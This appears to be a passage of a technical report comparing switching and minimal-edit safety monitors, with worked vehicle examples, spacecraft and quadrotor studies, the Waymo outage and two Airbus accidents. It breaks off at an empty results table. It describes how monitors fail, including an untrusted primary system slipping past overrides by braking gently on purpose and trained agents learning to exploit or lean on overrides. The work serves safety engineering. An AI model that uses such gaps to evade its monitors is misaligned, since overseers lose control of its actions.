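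When the optimisation failed, the simulated monitor passed the proposed action through. The primary system proposed nothing in these 5,000 runs, so the monitor then applied no control. If the primary system were active and untrusted, the same rule would remove the monitor's protection just when no acceptable action was available.

Constraints can also conflict across machines. Dunlap, van Wijk and Hobbs simulated five inspection craft from 2,000 starting states. One central filter for all five met every constraint in every run, while separate filters on each craft did so in 90.95% of runs. All the failures involved a rule against craft lining up with one another and the Sun. Each filter's calculations relied on its craft being able to accelerate away at the maximum rate. A craft that had to satisfy conflicting constraints sometimes couldn't, and the other filters couldn't account for this.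 Without the alignment rule, the separate filters also met every constraint in every run.

Checking constraints one at a time is therefore not enough, as *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) shows for linear systems that must stay outside several ellipsoids. For a single ellipsoid and unlimited control, it also shows that raising *α* doesn't help if the barrier condition is impossible to meet somewhere in the safe set. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025), however, gives conditions under which a system can keep several outputs between upper and lower limits and the quadratic program always has a unique solution. That proof also assumes unlimited control, which real brakes and thrusters don't provide.

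### Coming to rest in the wrong place

Even when the optimisation always has a solution, it guarantees only that *h* stays non-negative, so the system may never reach its goal. Researchers studying this problem usually assume that the primary system would reach the goal from any starting point without the filter, so that any failure to reach it is due to the filter.

Mestres and colleagues give the example of a robot that must stay inside a disc with its centre at (0, 2) and a radius of √10, about 3.16. Its goal is at (0, 0), inside the disc. The primary system would always reach the goal, but sometimes by a route that leaves the disc. At the point (3, 3), on the edge, the primary system proposes the velocity (9, 3). This points straight out of the disc, because the direction from the centre to that point is (3, 1). The closest acceptable velocity is zero, so the filter stops the robot. The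 point is also stable, so a robot that starts close enough to it ends up there. A straight line from the point to the goal lies entirely inside the disc, but the filter doesn't find it because it compares only velocities, not routes.

Control theorists call such points undesired equilibria. Mestres and colleagues show that this kind of filter can create them only on the boundary of the safe set, where the correction exactly cancels the motion the primary system would have produced. Their positions don't depend on *α* or on which barrier function describes the set, so changing either will not remove them. The distance measure *G* does affect them if there is more than one control input.

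For movement in a plane, Mestres and colleagues could also count the points where the robot gets stuck, provided that each one is either stable or a saddle, a point that almost every nearby path eventually leaves. Around a single bounded obstacle, the number is odd, with one more saddle than stable points. There is therefore always at least one saddle. A different filter would not solve this, since no continuous controller can steer safely around such an obstacle to the goal from every starting point. A lone saddle does little harm, because a robot stuck behind a round pillar needs only a nudge to slide past. Inside a bounded safe area with no holes, the number is even and can be zero, and half of the points are stable.

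Whether a robot gets stuck depends heavily on the shape of the obstacle. If the obstacle is peanut-shaped, a robot heading for a goal on the far side can settle in the dent. Mestres and colleagues prove that for one family of such shapes this happens however strongly the primary system pulls towards the goal. They also construct a case in which every linear primary controller that would otherwise reach the goal has a stable undesired equilibrium. But they show that linear systems with two state variables and one control input have no such equilibrium if the safe area is bounded, has a smooth edge and lies entirely in view of the goal.

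### Circling without arriving

A filtered system can also keep moving for ever without reaching its goal. In another example from Mestres and colleagues, a robot in three dimensions has to avoid a ball of radius 1 centred at (2, 0, 0), with its goal again at the origin. Without the filter, it would spiral in to the goal. With the filter, a robot on a particular circle of radius 0.92, on the far side of the ball from the goal, never leaves that circle. The proposed motion there combines a pull into the ball with a sideways rotation. The filter removes the pull and leaves the rotation, so the robot goes round the circle about once every 6.3 seconds. This repeating path, called a limit cycle, exists for every choice of *α*.

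In two dimensions, a designer can rule out limit cycles by making *α* large enough, as long as the unsafe region consists of finitely many pieces. Every bounded path then ends at the goal or at an undesired equilibrium. But a large *α* is safe only if the monitor decides often enough, as the vehicle table shows.

### States that the constraint leaves out

The filter protects only what *h* measures, and other parts of the state can grow without limit in the meantime. Choi and colleagues demonstrate this with three variables. The control *u* changes *x*₂, which changes *x*₁, and both affect *x*₃:

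*ẋ*₁ = *x*₂, *ẋ*₂ = *u*, *ẋ*₃ = 3*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *cx*₃.

The only constraint is that *x*₁ must not be negative. With *c* = −1, *x*₃ tends to decay on its own, and the filtered system reaches its target with little interference. With *c* = 1, *x*₃ tends to grow on its own. The unfiltered controller can still stabilize it, but the filtered system keeps *x*₁ non-negative while *x*₃ blows up.

The high-order filter keeps both *x*₁ and 2*x*₁ + *x*₂ non-negative. Their sum, 3*x*₁ + *x*₂, is therefore also non-negative, so *x*₃ always grows at a rate at least equal to its own value. If *x*₃ starts at 1, it exceeds 22,000 within ten seconds. Bringing it down would require making 3*x*₁ + *x*₂ negative, which the filter prevents.

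Control engineers call a system minimum phase if the variables left out of the controlled output settle by themselves while the output is held steady. Choi and colleagues adapted the idea to filters. For linear systems with one control input, they can guarantee that the whole state stays bounded only if the left-out variables are stable on their own. The requirement is weaker for nonlinear systems, because movement within the safe set can sometimes stabilise those variables. The constants that play the role of *α* must then be large enough to allow that movement. In a simulation of a pole balanced on a cart, a filter that only kept the pole within 60° of upright let the cart drift away. A controller designed to stop the drift failed with the constants set to 2 and succeeded with them set to 10.

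A second control input can also help. When Choi and colleagues added a motor at the base of the pole and a second constraint in the optimisation to stabilise the cart, the pole reached its target angle and the cart stopped drifting. In other cases the rule itself causes the failure. Mestres and colleagues show that any linear system with fewer control inputs than state variables has some safe set in which every controller lets the state grow without limit from some starting points. A fallback that followed the same rule would fail there too, so the designer has to change the rule.

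*Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (Mestres, Mousavi and Ames, 2026) makes the conditions more precise for linear systems with one linear constraint. It gives a test based on the equations that govern the system while the filter is correcting it. If the matrix in those equations has a positive real eigenvalue, which means that some pattern of motion grows exponentially, some starting points lead to unbounded paths.

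*Regions of Attraction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Stable Planar Linear Systems* (Kiss, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with only two state variables, whether every starting point leads to the goal depends on the sign of one number, *k*, which describes motion along the boundary while the filter is active. If that motion dies out or stays steady, every starting point leads to the goal, whatever the value of *α*. If it grows, only some do, and *α* affects which. In one lightly damped example with *α* at 0.20 on a rescaled time axis, a closed loop surrounds all the starting points that lead to the goal. When *α* is above about 0.30, that loop no longer exists, but some starting points still don't lead to the goal.

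A system with more variables can be stable with the filter active and stable with it inactive, yet diverge because it keeps switching between the two. *Safe Stabilising Full-Order Affine Control Barrier Functions for Linear Systems (Extended)* (2026) describes an example, and its remedy is to design the primary controller to be safe and stable by itself, so that the filter never has to act. An engineer who controls both components can do this, but a monitor for an untrusted system can't rely on it, because the guarantees of reaching the goal, unlike the guarantee of safety, depend on what the primary system does.

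## How much each design costs when the primary system behaves well

If the primary system would have stayed safe by itself, every override is a cost with no benefit. Four costs need separate measurement, because a design can do well on one and badly on another:

- how often the monitor overrides the primary system
- how much each override changes the action
- how much of the task the system finishes late or not at all
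- how much computation the monitor needs

Auto GCAS, for example, overrides pilots very rarely, but each override is a 5 g pull-up. By contrast, every edit to the filtered robot's actions was the smallest possible, but the robot still stopped permanently at the edge of its disc and failed its whole task.

### Smaller changes, but more of them

A minimal edit usually changes the proposed action less than the fallback does. For the vehicle 50 m from the wall, the minimal edit changed the proposed acceleration by 4.34 m/s², while the fallback changed it by 7 m/s².

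Switching can lead to fewer overrides than minimal editing. Suppose the vehicle is 92 m from the wall and moving at 20 m/s. A careful driver holds that speed for two seconds, then brakes at 4 m/s² and stops 2 m short of the wall. The switching monitor accepts all these decisions because the distance left is always more than the vehicle needs to stop.

An editing filter that uses the barrier condition with *α* = 0.5 does not accept them all. After one second the vehicle is 72 m from the wall and has 32 m to spare. The condition then limits the acceleration to −5 + 5 × 0.5 × 32/20 = −1 m/s², so the filter brakes gently while the driver still wants to hold the speed. If the driver then brakes at 4 m/s² as planned, the vehicle stops 7.4 m from the wall. A driver who had to reach a loading bay 2 m from the wall would have to creep forward another 5.4 m.

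The filter steps in early because *α* is small, but editing doesn't require a small *α*. With *α* = 1, the filter would have accepted every decision, as would an editing rule that checked only whether the next state was in the safe set. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, let the engineer choose when the filter starts acting. They note that filters based on a precomputed safe set typically act only at its boundary, while barrier functions make the starting point adjustable but are harder to construct. Their method builds the barrier function directly from a convex safe set and uses a single parameter to set how early and how strongly the filter acts.

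Early overrides can also reduce total interference, because making the smallest edit now can force a larger one later, as in the original vehicle example. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) describes a filter that learns to estimate how much it will have to change the primary system's actions in future. It can then make a small correction now, even to an acceptable action, if that avoids larger ones later. A simple count of overrides might make such a filter look worse than an ordinary one even when it interferes less overall. The estimate assumes a fixed primary controller, so developers who retrain theirs would probably have to learn the estimate again.

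### Four filters on one spacecraft

Dunlap and colleagues compared the two designs directly in their 2021 docking study. They simulated a 12 kg spacecraft that starts 9.85 km from a passive one and has to dock with it. The moving spacecraft may not exceed 10 m/s along any axis, and a second speed limit falls as it gets closer, down to 0.2 m/s at contact. The primary controller is aggressive and does not account for either limit.

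The experiment compared four filters, pairing each kind of override with each kind of test (a safe set written down in advance or a simulated backup trajectory). All four started from the same state and kept the spacecraft safe. The computing times are averages over 100 simulations, relative to the fastest filter.

| Filter | What an override does | Behaviour near the speed limits | Relative computing time |
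|---|---|---|---|
| Switching, set written in advance | Applies the thrust that holds the craft at the limit | Follows the limit | 1.00 |
| Editing, set written in advance | Applies the closest thrust that meets the barrier conditions | Acts early and never reaches the limit | 3.25 |
| Switching, simulated trajectory | Steers towards an orbit that is safe without thrust | Chatters | 11.31 |
| Editing, simulated trajectory | Applies the closest thrust that meets conditions along the trajectory | Looks identical to the other editing filter | 13.33 |

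With a set written down in advance, editing took more than three times as long as switching. With simulation, editing took only 18% longer, because both filters spent most of their time computing the backup trajectory. Replacing the set with simulation multiplied computing time by 11 for switching and by 4 for editing. In this study, the choice of test affected computing time more than the choice of override did. The simulated trajectories lasted only five seconds, and longer ones would take more time to compute.

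The difference in chattering is harder to interpret, because the two switching filters had different fallbacks. One steered the craft to a parking orbit. The other calculated the thrust that would keep the craft exactly at the limit, which is closer to an edit than to a separate trusted system. This second filter also needed a fixed order of priority for when the craft was about to break several limits at once, whereas the editing filters handled all the limits together.

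Dunlap and colleagues recommend writing down the safe set in advance if possible, because this saves a lot of computation, and simulating a backup trajectory when the system is too complex for that. They recommend switching when processing power is scarce or a simulation has to run faster than real time. For physical tests and real operations, they prefer editing if the computer is fast enough, because editing interferes less with the primary controller and handles several constraints better.

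The timings support the advice on computation. The claim about interference has weaker support, because the study does not report the number of overrides, fuel consumption or docking time for any filter. Its primary controller kept pushing against the limits, so the results cannot show how much performance a well-behaved one would lose. The scenario also made monitoring easy. The thrusters were strong enough that every state within the speed limits was in the safe set, so there was no need to compute a smaller set, as there is in the vehicle and wall example.

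In a second comparison, *Ensuring Quadrotor Safety Through Geofencing with Run Time Assurance* (De la Barcena, 2023), an undergraduate honours thesis, applied both designs to simulated quadcopters that flew several different missions and had to stay inside an invisible cube. The fence has a separate barrier function for each direction of flight. Measured conservatism depends on the mission, because the same fence doesn't hinder a drone hovering in the middle of the cube but may greatly hinder one that has to work along its edges. Both studies used simulations, so neither measures how much the overrides would hinder a physical aircraft or spacecraft.

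### Computing time on space hardware

Engineers need absolute times, not relative ones, to tell whether a filter is fast enough. Processors that can withstand radiation are often years behind ordinary ones, so Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues timed editing filters on four boards suitable for spacecraft in *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance* (2024). The task was to inspect another spacecraft under six constraints. They estimated that the controller and filter together would need to run at most ten times a second, which allows 100 milliseconds per decision.

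These results are for the one radiation-tolerant board, with random actions used in place of the primary system's. The typical time is the mean of the middle half of the measurements.

| Editing filter | Typical time (ms) | Slowest observed (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier condition, set written in advance | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| Simulated backup trajectory, 2 steps | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Simulated backup trajectory, 20 steps | 5.5 | 9.2 |
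| Condition on the predicted next state | 4–15 | 60,000 |

The last filter predicts the state 1 or 10 seconds ahead and constrains that state instead of the present rate of change. This suits a monitor that decides infrequently, but it usually makes the optimisation problem nonlinear, and standard methods may take very long to solve it. The typical solve time seems acceptable, but in the worst cases the solver was still running when it reached the researchers' one-minute limit.

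This filter's running time also depended on what the primary system proposed. With a trained neural network that received the full set of sensor inputs, the slowest decision on the same board took 62 ms. With random proposals, some decisions reached the one-minute limit. The researchers explain that the solver needs fewer steps when the proposal is already safe. A test with only a well-behaved primary system would therefore miss the delays that a badly behaved one can cause.

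On the three commercial boards, the filters that used a written-down set or a simulated trajectory typically took 3 to 35 ms. The study concludes that every filter except the one based on the predicted next state can meet the 100 ms target, and its measurements support this for starting states inside the safe set. From states that might lie outside it, the slowest decision with random proposals took 148 ms for a filter with a written-down set on one board, and 543 ms for a filter with a simulated trajectory on another. A late answer is most dangerous in these states, so a designer needs to specify what the system does if the optimisation doesn't finish in time.

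The study did not time switching filters, but their workload is more predictable, because evaluating a barrier function or simulating a fixed number of steps takes about the same amount of computation whatever action the AI proposes. The workload of editing filters can also be made more predictable. *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for the edited action, so the monitor does not have to run a solver at each decision. The formula differs between regions, and the method keeps using the same one until it detects that the system has entered another region.

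Even a small processor can run an editing filter. Singletary, Swann and colleagues (2022) ran one based on backup controllers on a 10-gram microcontroller aboard a racing drone flying at more than 100 km/h. They describe its changes to the pilots' commands as smooth and minimally conservative.

### Many fallbacks at once

A fallback can cause the most disruption when it stops many systems at once, and an average override rate doesn't show whether this happens. If each car in a fleet of 1,000 driverless cars spends 0.1% of its time stopped in a fallback, and the stops are independent, about one car is stopped at any moment and hardly anyone notices. The average would be the same if all 1,000 cars stopped together for 43 minutes once a month.

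Something closer to the second case happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city's electricity customers (Fortune, 2025) and traffic lights went dark. Waymo had about 1,000 driverless taxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). It designed them to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car requests confirmation from a remote employee before it crosses and waits until someone answers. The wait is in effect a fallback. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" when its fleet was smaller.

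The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that the cars had no notable problems in the first hours. At about 5 pm the number of requests rose far above normal and answers took longer, so some cars waited at intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

These delays can grow quickly once requests exceed what the staff can handle. Suppose ten employees can each answer one request a minute. They can keep up with nine requests a minute, but if twelve arrive, the queue grows by two a minute. After an hour, 120 cars are waiting and a new request takes 12 minutes to reach the front. Waymo has about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco, but it has not said how many cars each assistant serves.

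Between noon and 11 pm, the 829 Waymo cars that spent time in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. In over 96% of cases, the car then drove on autonomously. These stops can't all be counted as unnecessary fallbacks. Waymo says the total includes cars held up by congestion or by other drivers, and a car that drove on after an employee confirmed its plan might have made a mistake without that check.

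The stops also caused problems for people outside the cars. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six the previous Saturday. One stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. The agency acknowledges that it cannot fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

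Stopping is a reasonable fallback for one car, but a stopped car obstructs other vehicles. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, points out that some of the robotaxis were blocking each other, so someone might have had to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the monitor and the remote staff treat each car as independent. Minimal edits might not have prevented the jam either, because a car at an intersection has no useful option between entering it and waiting.

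Waymo has since changed when the fallback applies. Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that Waymo can now notify its whole fleet of a regional outage, so the cars don't need to contact remote staff at dark signals. The company also gets an alert when requests suddenly increase. These measures should make another power cut less disruptive, but they remove a human check from some crossings.

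They don't help with other events that stop many cars together. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars stalled among the crowds and traffic around San Francisco's fireworks, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026). In Wuhan on 31 March, at least 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in the road, a traffic police officer said in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The common cause there was apparently inside the system. Caixin Global (2026) reported that a suspected system failure had triggered safety stops, which left some passengers stranded on an expressway.

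## What happens when the monitor's model is wrong

The vehicle calculations so far assumed that the brakes can deliver the 5 m/s² in the monitor's model. If they cannot, neither design can guarantee safety, because both guarantees depend on correct predictions. The designs can still differ in how much error they tolerate and how badly they fail.

### What each design has to know

To decide whether to accept a proposal, either monitor needs to know:

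- the system's present state
- the effect of the proposed action
- the safe set

After a rejection, an editing monitor also has to predict the effect of every candidate edit. A switching monitor has to predict only how its fallback will behave, but often many steps ahead, and small errors accumulate over those steps.

Errors in the three listed items affect both designs. The most dangerous errors make the monitor accept an unsafe proposal, so no override happens and the type of override makes no difference.

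Errors in the monitor's model are common outdoors. In *"Provably Safe" in the Wild*, Ho, Shih and colleagues (2020) used barrier functions to guard a quadrotor that navigated by camera, and the quadrotor failed to stay safe in 4 of 16 field tests. The main causes were sudden errors in the estimated state, disturbances missing from the model, and a delay between commanding an acceleration and getting it. A monitor that switches to a trusted fallback would have faced the same problems, including the delay, which would make the fallback start late. The tests didn't include such a monitor, so they don't show whether it would have failed less often.

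According to Krasowski and colleagues, methods that give hard guarantees, whether they replace actions or project them, require a model that covers everything the real system might do. If engineers can't put firm limits on the model's errors, they can use probabilistic methods instead, but these occasionally let an unsafe action through.

### The vehicle with weaker brakes

The vehicle is again 50 m from the wall at 20 m/s, and the primary system proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s². The monitor's model still uses a braking rate of 5 m/s², but the brakes can now deliver only 4 m/s². Both designs reject the proposal, as before.

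Under the minimal edit, the vehicle brakes at 2.34 m/s², which the weak brakes can still deliver. After one second it is 31.17 m from the wall and moving at 17.66 m/s, exactly as the model predicted, so the monitor has had no sign of the error. The monitor then orders full braking, but the brakes deliver only 4 m/s². The vehicle needs 17.66²/8 = 39 m to stop, so it hits the wall at about 7.9 m/s (28 km/h).

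The fallback brakes fully from the start. Stopping from 20 m/s at 4 m/s² takes 20²/8 = 50 m, so the vehicle stops exactly at the wall. With good brakes it would have stopped 10 m before the wall, and the weaker brakes use up all of that margin. Full braking also reveals the error early, because after one second the vehicle is moving at 16 m/s instead of the predicted 15.

The table repeats the calculation for other brakes. The fallback has a latch that keeps it in control until the vehicle stops, and the editing monitor brakes fully after the first second.

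| True braking limit (m/s²) | Minimal edit | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | Stops at the wall | Stops 10 m short |
| 4.5 | Hits the wall at 5.6 m/s | Stops 5.6 m short |
| 4.0 | Hits the wall at 7.9 m/s | Stops at the wall |
| 3.5 | Hits the wall at 9.7 m/s | Hits the wall at 7.1 m/s |

In this situation the edit fails with any shortfall in braking, while the fallback tolerates a shortfall of 20%.

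The edit does even worse if the brakes are weak throughout their range. If they deliver only 80% of the commanded braking, the edited command of 2.34 m/s² produces only 1.88 m/s², and the vehicle hits the wall at about 9 m/s. The fallback still stops the vehicle at the wall because it already commanded full braking.

However, the fallback's advantage depends on what the primary system proposes. Suppose it proposes to brake at 2.34 m/s², the same braking as in the minimal edit. This is barely safe according to the model, so both monitors accept it. One second later the vehicle is again 31.17 m from the wall at 17.66 m/s. Both monitors now order full braking, and the vehicle hits the wall at 7.9 m/s in either case.

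The fallback did better in the first case only because the proposal was dangerous enough to trigger it while the vehicle still had 10 m to spare. A primary system that brakes gently, by accident or on purpose, can use up that distance without triggering any override. If a designer must allow for every possible primary system, both monitors need a margin in their safe sets to tolerate any braking shortfall.

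### The case for moving as far from danger as possible

*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) gives a more general argument for a full safety action. It treats safety as a game between the controller and a disturbance, which stands for everything the model leaves out. Let *V*(*s*) be the smallest clearance from failure the system will ever have if it starts in state *s*, the controller plays as well as possible, and the disturbance is as harmful as the designer's bound allows. The safe set is every state where *V* is at least zero. For the vehicle with no disturbance, *V* is the spare distance.

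Fisac and colleagues' monitor lets the primary system act freely while *V* is positive. When *V* reaches zero, the monitor executes the action with the greatest predicted increase in *V*. The researchers acknowledge that a projection (a minimal edit) would be enough in principle, since the system stays safe as long as *V* doesn't fall below zero. They prefer the stronger action because the model may be wrong.

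Their reasoning uses the contours of *V*, the sets of states that share the same value. Suppose the real disturbance stays within the assumed bound everywhere on one contour. The safest action then prevents the system from crossing that contour towards danger, even if the model is wrong elsewhere. When *V* is high, many contours lie between the system and failure, and the bound has to hold on only one of them. If an edit holds the system at *V* = 0, only the last contour remains, so the bound has to hold there.

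They also had the monitor compare the system's actual motion with the predicted motion during operation and update the probability that the disturbance lies within the bound. If this probability falls below a threshold, the monitor takes over even when the system is in the middle of the safe set.

Fisac and colleagues tested this on a small quadrotor learning to follow a slowly rising and falling path. The monitor's bound allowed for unmodelled vertical accelerations of up to 2 m/s². About 45 seconds into the flight, they switched on a fan on the floor, angled slightly upwards so that its effect grew as the quadrotor descended. Without the online check, the quadrotor hit the ground repeatedly. With the check, the monitor detected the mismatch, overrode the learning controller and kept the quadrotor out of the disturbed air for the rest of the flight.

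The experiment is good evidence for checking the model during operation, but it doesn't show that a full safety action beats an edit, because both flights used only the full safety action. The flight without the check shows that even the strongest available action can come too late. The argument about contours still holds, but it shows only that more clearance is better, not that a fallback is the only way to get it.

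### Keeping a margin in the edit

An editing monitor can also keep clearance if the designer builds a margin into its safe set. Suppose the monitor assumes braking of 4 m/s² when the brakes usually deliver 5. The safe set is then every state with *d* ≥ *v*²/8. At 50 m and 20 m/s, the vehicle is on the edge of this set, so the closest acceptable action is to brake at 4 m/s². On the weak brakes, the vehicle stops at the wall, as it did with the fallback.

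This margin also handles the case in which both designs failed. Gentle braking at 2.34 m/s² would leave the vehicle 31.17 m from the wall when it needs 39 m, so the monitor now rejects it, as would a switching monitor with the same safe set. In this example, adding a margin to the safe set protects against more proposals than changing from editing to switching does.

A smaller *α* in the barrier condition gives some of the same protection, because the filter brakes earlier. With *α* = 0.5, the filter starts by braking at 3.75 m/s², and the vehicle with weak brakes hits the wall at about 3 m/s instead of 7.9 m/s. But the extra clearance from braking earlier shrinks to zero at the boundary of the safe set, so a smaller *α* cannot replace a margin in the set itself.

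The effect of the margin depends on the vehicle's speed and on how the primary system drives. Assuming braking of 4 m/s² instead of 5 adds 25% to the required distance, which is 10 m at 20 m/s and 22.5 m at 30 m/s. This would not affect the careful driver from the earlier comparison, who holds 20 m/s until 52 m from the wall and then brakes at 4 m/s². If the monitor assumed only 3 m/s², the vehicle would need almost 67 m to stop from 20 m/s. The editing monitor would then override the driver one second before the planned braking and brake at about 2.2 m/s². A switching monitor with a 3 m/s² fallback would brake harder.

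A fixed buffer of 10 m would also have saved the vehicle with weak brakes. But it would stop every vehicle 10 m from the wall, so the driver could never reach a loading bay 2 m from the wall. The margin based on weaker braking avoids this problem because it shrinks to zero as the vehicle slows down.

### Choosing how much error to allow for

Robust filters set the margin using a bound on the disturbance that the designer specifies. The monitor accepts an action only if the system stays safe under every disturbance within that bound. For the vehicle, allowing for an unmodelled forward push of up to 1 m/s² gives the same safe set as assuming the brakes decelerate it at 4 m/s².

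The calculation is harder when the disturbance affects several variables over many seconds. *Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Attitude Control Under Nondeterministic Assumptions* (Abate, Mote and colleagues, 2022) does it for a spacecraft mock-up that turns on an almost frictionless air bearing. A person with a joystick tried to point the craft's laser into a ring about 5.5 m away, and a switching monitor had to keep the beam at least 5° from the ring's centre. The bound allowed for disturbing torques of up to 0.02 N m about each axis, which is 1% of the controller's torque limit about one axis (2 N m) and 4% of its limit about the other two (0.5 N m).

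Ten times a second, the monitor ran the simulation test described earlier, but it predicted boxes, each giving a range for every variable, instead of single states. The first boxes contained every state the craft could reach if the person's command continued for 0.6 seconds, and later boxes covered the next 15 seconds under the fallback. The monitor accepted the command only if every box under the fallback avoided the forbidden directions and the last one lay inside the backup set.

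A method called mixed monotonicity lets the monitor compute the boxes quickly. The monitor simulates one system with twice as many variables, which tracks the lowest and highest corners of the box, instead of simulating many possible disturbances. Computing all 156 boxes took about 1 millisecond on average, out of the 100 available.

The boxes include some states that the craft could never reach, so the monitor can reject a safe command. When Abate and colleagues rewrote the equations in terms of angular momentum instead of angular velocity, the boxes became much tighter for the same disturbance. Part of a robust filter's conservatism therefore comes from the method of calculation rather than the uncertainty, and better methods can remove that part without reducing safety.

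In the demonstration, the laser never entered the forbidden region. But the test treated the craft's inertia as known and did not include disturbances deliberately larger than the bound. The test shows that a robust filter can run fast enough on real hardware, but not how the filter fails when the bound is wrong. The approach also works for edits, and the spacecraft inspection filter described earlier uses it to allow for orbital motion.

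A monitor can also estimate its bounds from data. In another quadrotor flight by Fisac and colleagues, the monitor began with a cautious bound of 1.5 m/s² on the disturbance, then replaced it with one estimated from the quadrotor's motion. The estimate used a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts an unknown function along with the uncertainty of the prediction. At each state, the monitor used the range that should contain the disturbance with 95% probability.

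The first estimate used only ten seconds of data and gave a safe set that was too large. The quadrotor soon measured disturbances close to the edge of the new bound, so the online check intervened several times and kept it away from the ground. An estimate from 20 seconds of data gave a safe set between the first two in size, and the check did not intervene again. Demanding a probability closer to 100% would have widened the bound, but Fisac and colleagues warn that the safe set can then become very small or even empty.

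### Two airliners with bad sensor data

A margin for weak brakes does not help if the monitor's estimate of the vehicle's position is wrong. Two accidents involving Airbus A330s show what can happen when a monitor's sensors fail. The A330's flight computers normally limit the angle of attack, the angle at which air meets the wing, because the wing stalls and loses lift if the angle is too large.

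On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet near Western Australia when one of its three air data units began to send occasional false values. Two minutes later the aircraft suddenly pitched nose-down, and within another three minutes it did so again. The Australian accident investigator, the ATSB, found in *In-flight upset* (2011) that the flight computers had commanded both movements in response to false angle-of-attack readings. The first command lasted less than two seconds, but the movement threw almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and 9 of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously.

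To guard against bad data, the computers normally averaged the first two sensors' readings. If either sensor differed sharply from the other two, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This worked for a single spike but not for spikes 1.2 seconds apart. Design reviews, a safety assessment, simulations and tests had missed the flaw, and ATSB knew of no other case in over 28 million flight hours. Airbus then redesigned the algorithm so that false data from any one unit cannot affect it, according to ATSB's *Safety issue* (2011).

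The A330's protection resembles an edit more than a fallback, because it limits what the pilots can command and otherwise leaves them flying. But it does not look for the acceptable action closest to their command, and on this flight the pilots had given no dangerous command to correct. A switching monitor with the same false reading would also have intervened, possibly for longer. The accident therefore illustrates an error that both designs can make, and how much harm an unnecessary override can do.

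On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic when ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The measured speeds no longer agreed, but this time the computers did not act on the bad data. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to alternate law, a mode without angle-of-attack protection. The French investigator, BEA, found that the crew's control inputs then destabilised the flight path (*Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009*, 2012). The aircraft climbed, stalled and hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

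The normal protection would have prevented a stall even if a pilot had held the stick fully back, but without it the crew had only a warning. They never mentioned the warning, and BEA considers it possible that the pilot flying still believed the aircraft could not stall. The warning also stopped when all three measured speeds fell below 60 knots, because the computers then treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid, although the aircraft was still stalled. BEA concluded that these interruptions made the situation harder for the captain to understand when he returned to the cockpit.

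The handover resembles switching, but it lacked the essential part, a simpler system that engineers had already verified for that situation. The computers instead gave control to the people whose commands the protection normally limits. In this report's terms, the monitor withdrew and left the primary system in charge, so the accident provides little evidence about how well a trusted fallback would have worked.

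On Qantas 72 the computers acted on false data, and on Air France 447 they stopped acting when the data became inconsistent. The designer therefore has to both detect bad data and decide what takes control afterwards, and that system must not depend on the failed sensor. According to BEA, ice usually blocks airspeed probes for only one or two minutes. A fallback could have held the aircraft's attitude and thrust steady for that long without an airspeed reading.

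## Whether the primary system can come to depend on overrides or exploit them

Developers often keep the monitor on while they train a primary system, because a learning system tries many unsafe actions before it learns better ones. The monitor prevents the damage, but it also hides the consequences from the system. If a driving system proposes to accelerate towards a wall and the monitor brakes every time, the system has no incentive to learn to brake. It then depends on the monitor, which causes trouble if someone later removes or relaxes the monitor, or if the monitor's model is wrong. Training can teach a system to exploit overrides in the same way, even if the system has no hostile goal.

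### 880 trained agents

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents to find out how often agents become dependent on overrides. They distrusted earlier comparisons because some studies had given only the safe agents an easier range of starting states, or had tuned only the safe method's settings. When they corrected for this, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

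The agents learned to balance a pendulum or to dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. The spacecraft starts at rest 100 to 150 m from its target and must come within 20 m at no more than 0.2 m/s. On the way it must obey a speed limit that falls from about 0.5 m/s at 150 m to 0.24 m/s at 20 m. The filters used the same four combinations of override and test as in the earlier docking comparison.

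There were five ways of training:

- no filter and no penalty
- no filter, with a penalty for breaking a limit
- a filter, with no penalty for overrides
- a filter, with a penalty for each override
- a filter, with the executed action recorded as if the agent had proposed it

The study used two learning algorithms. PPO learns only from what the current version of the agent has just done, while SAC also reuses older experience. Each combination had ten agents with different random seeds, and each agent flew its test episodes both with the filter on and with it off. These are the results for PPO agents that trained with a filter in two-dimensional docking:

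| Filter | Penalty for overrides | Success, filter on | Success, filter off | Overrides per episode | Violations per episode, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
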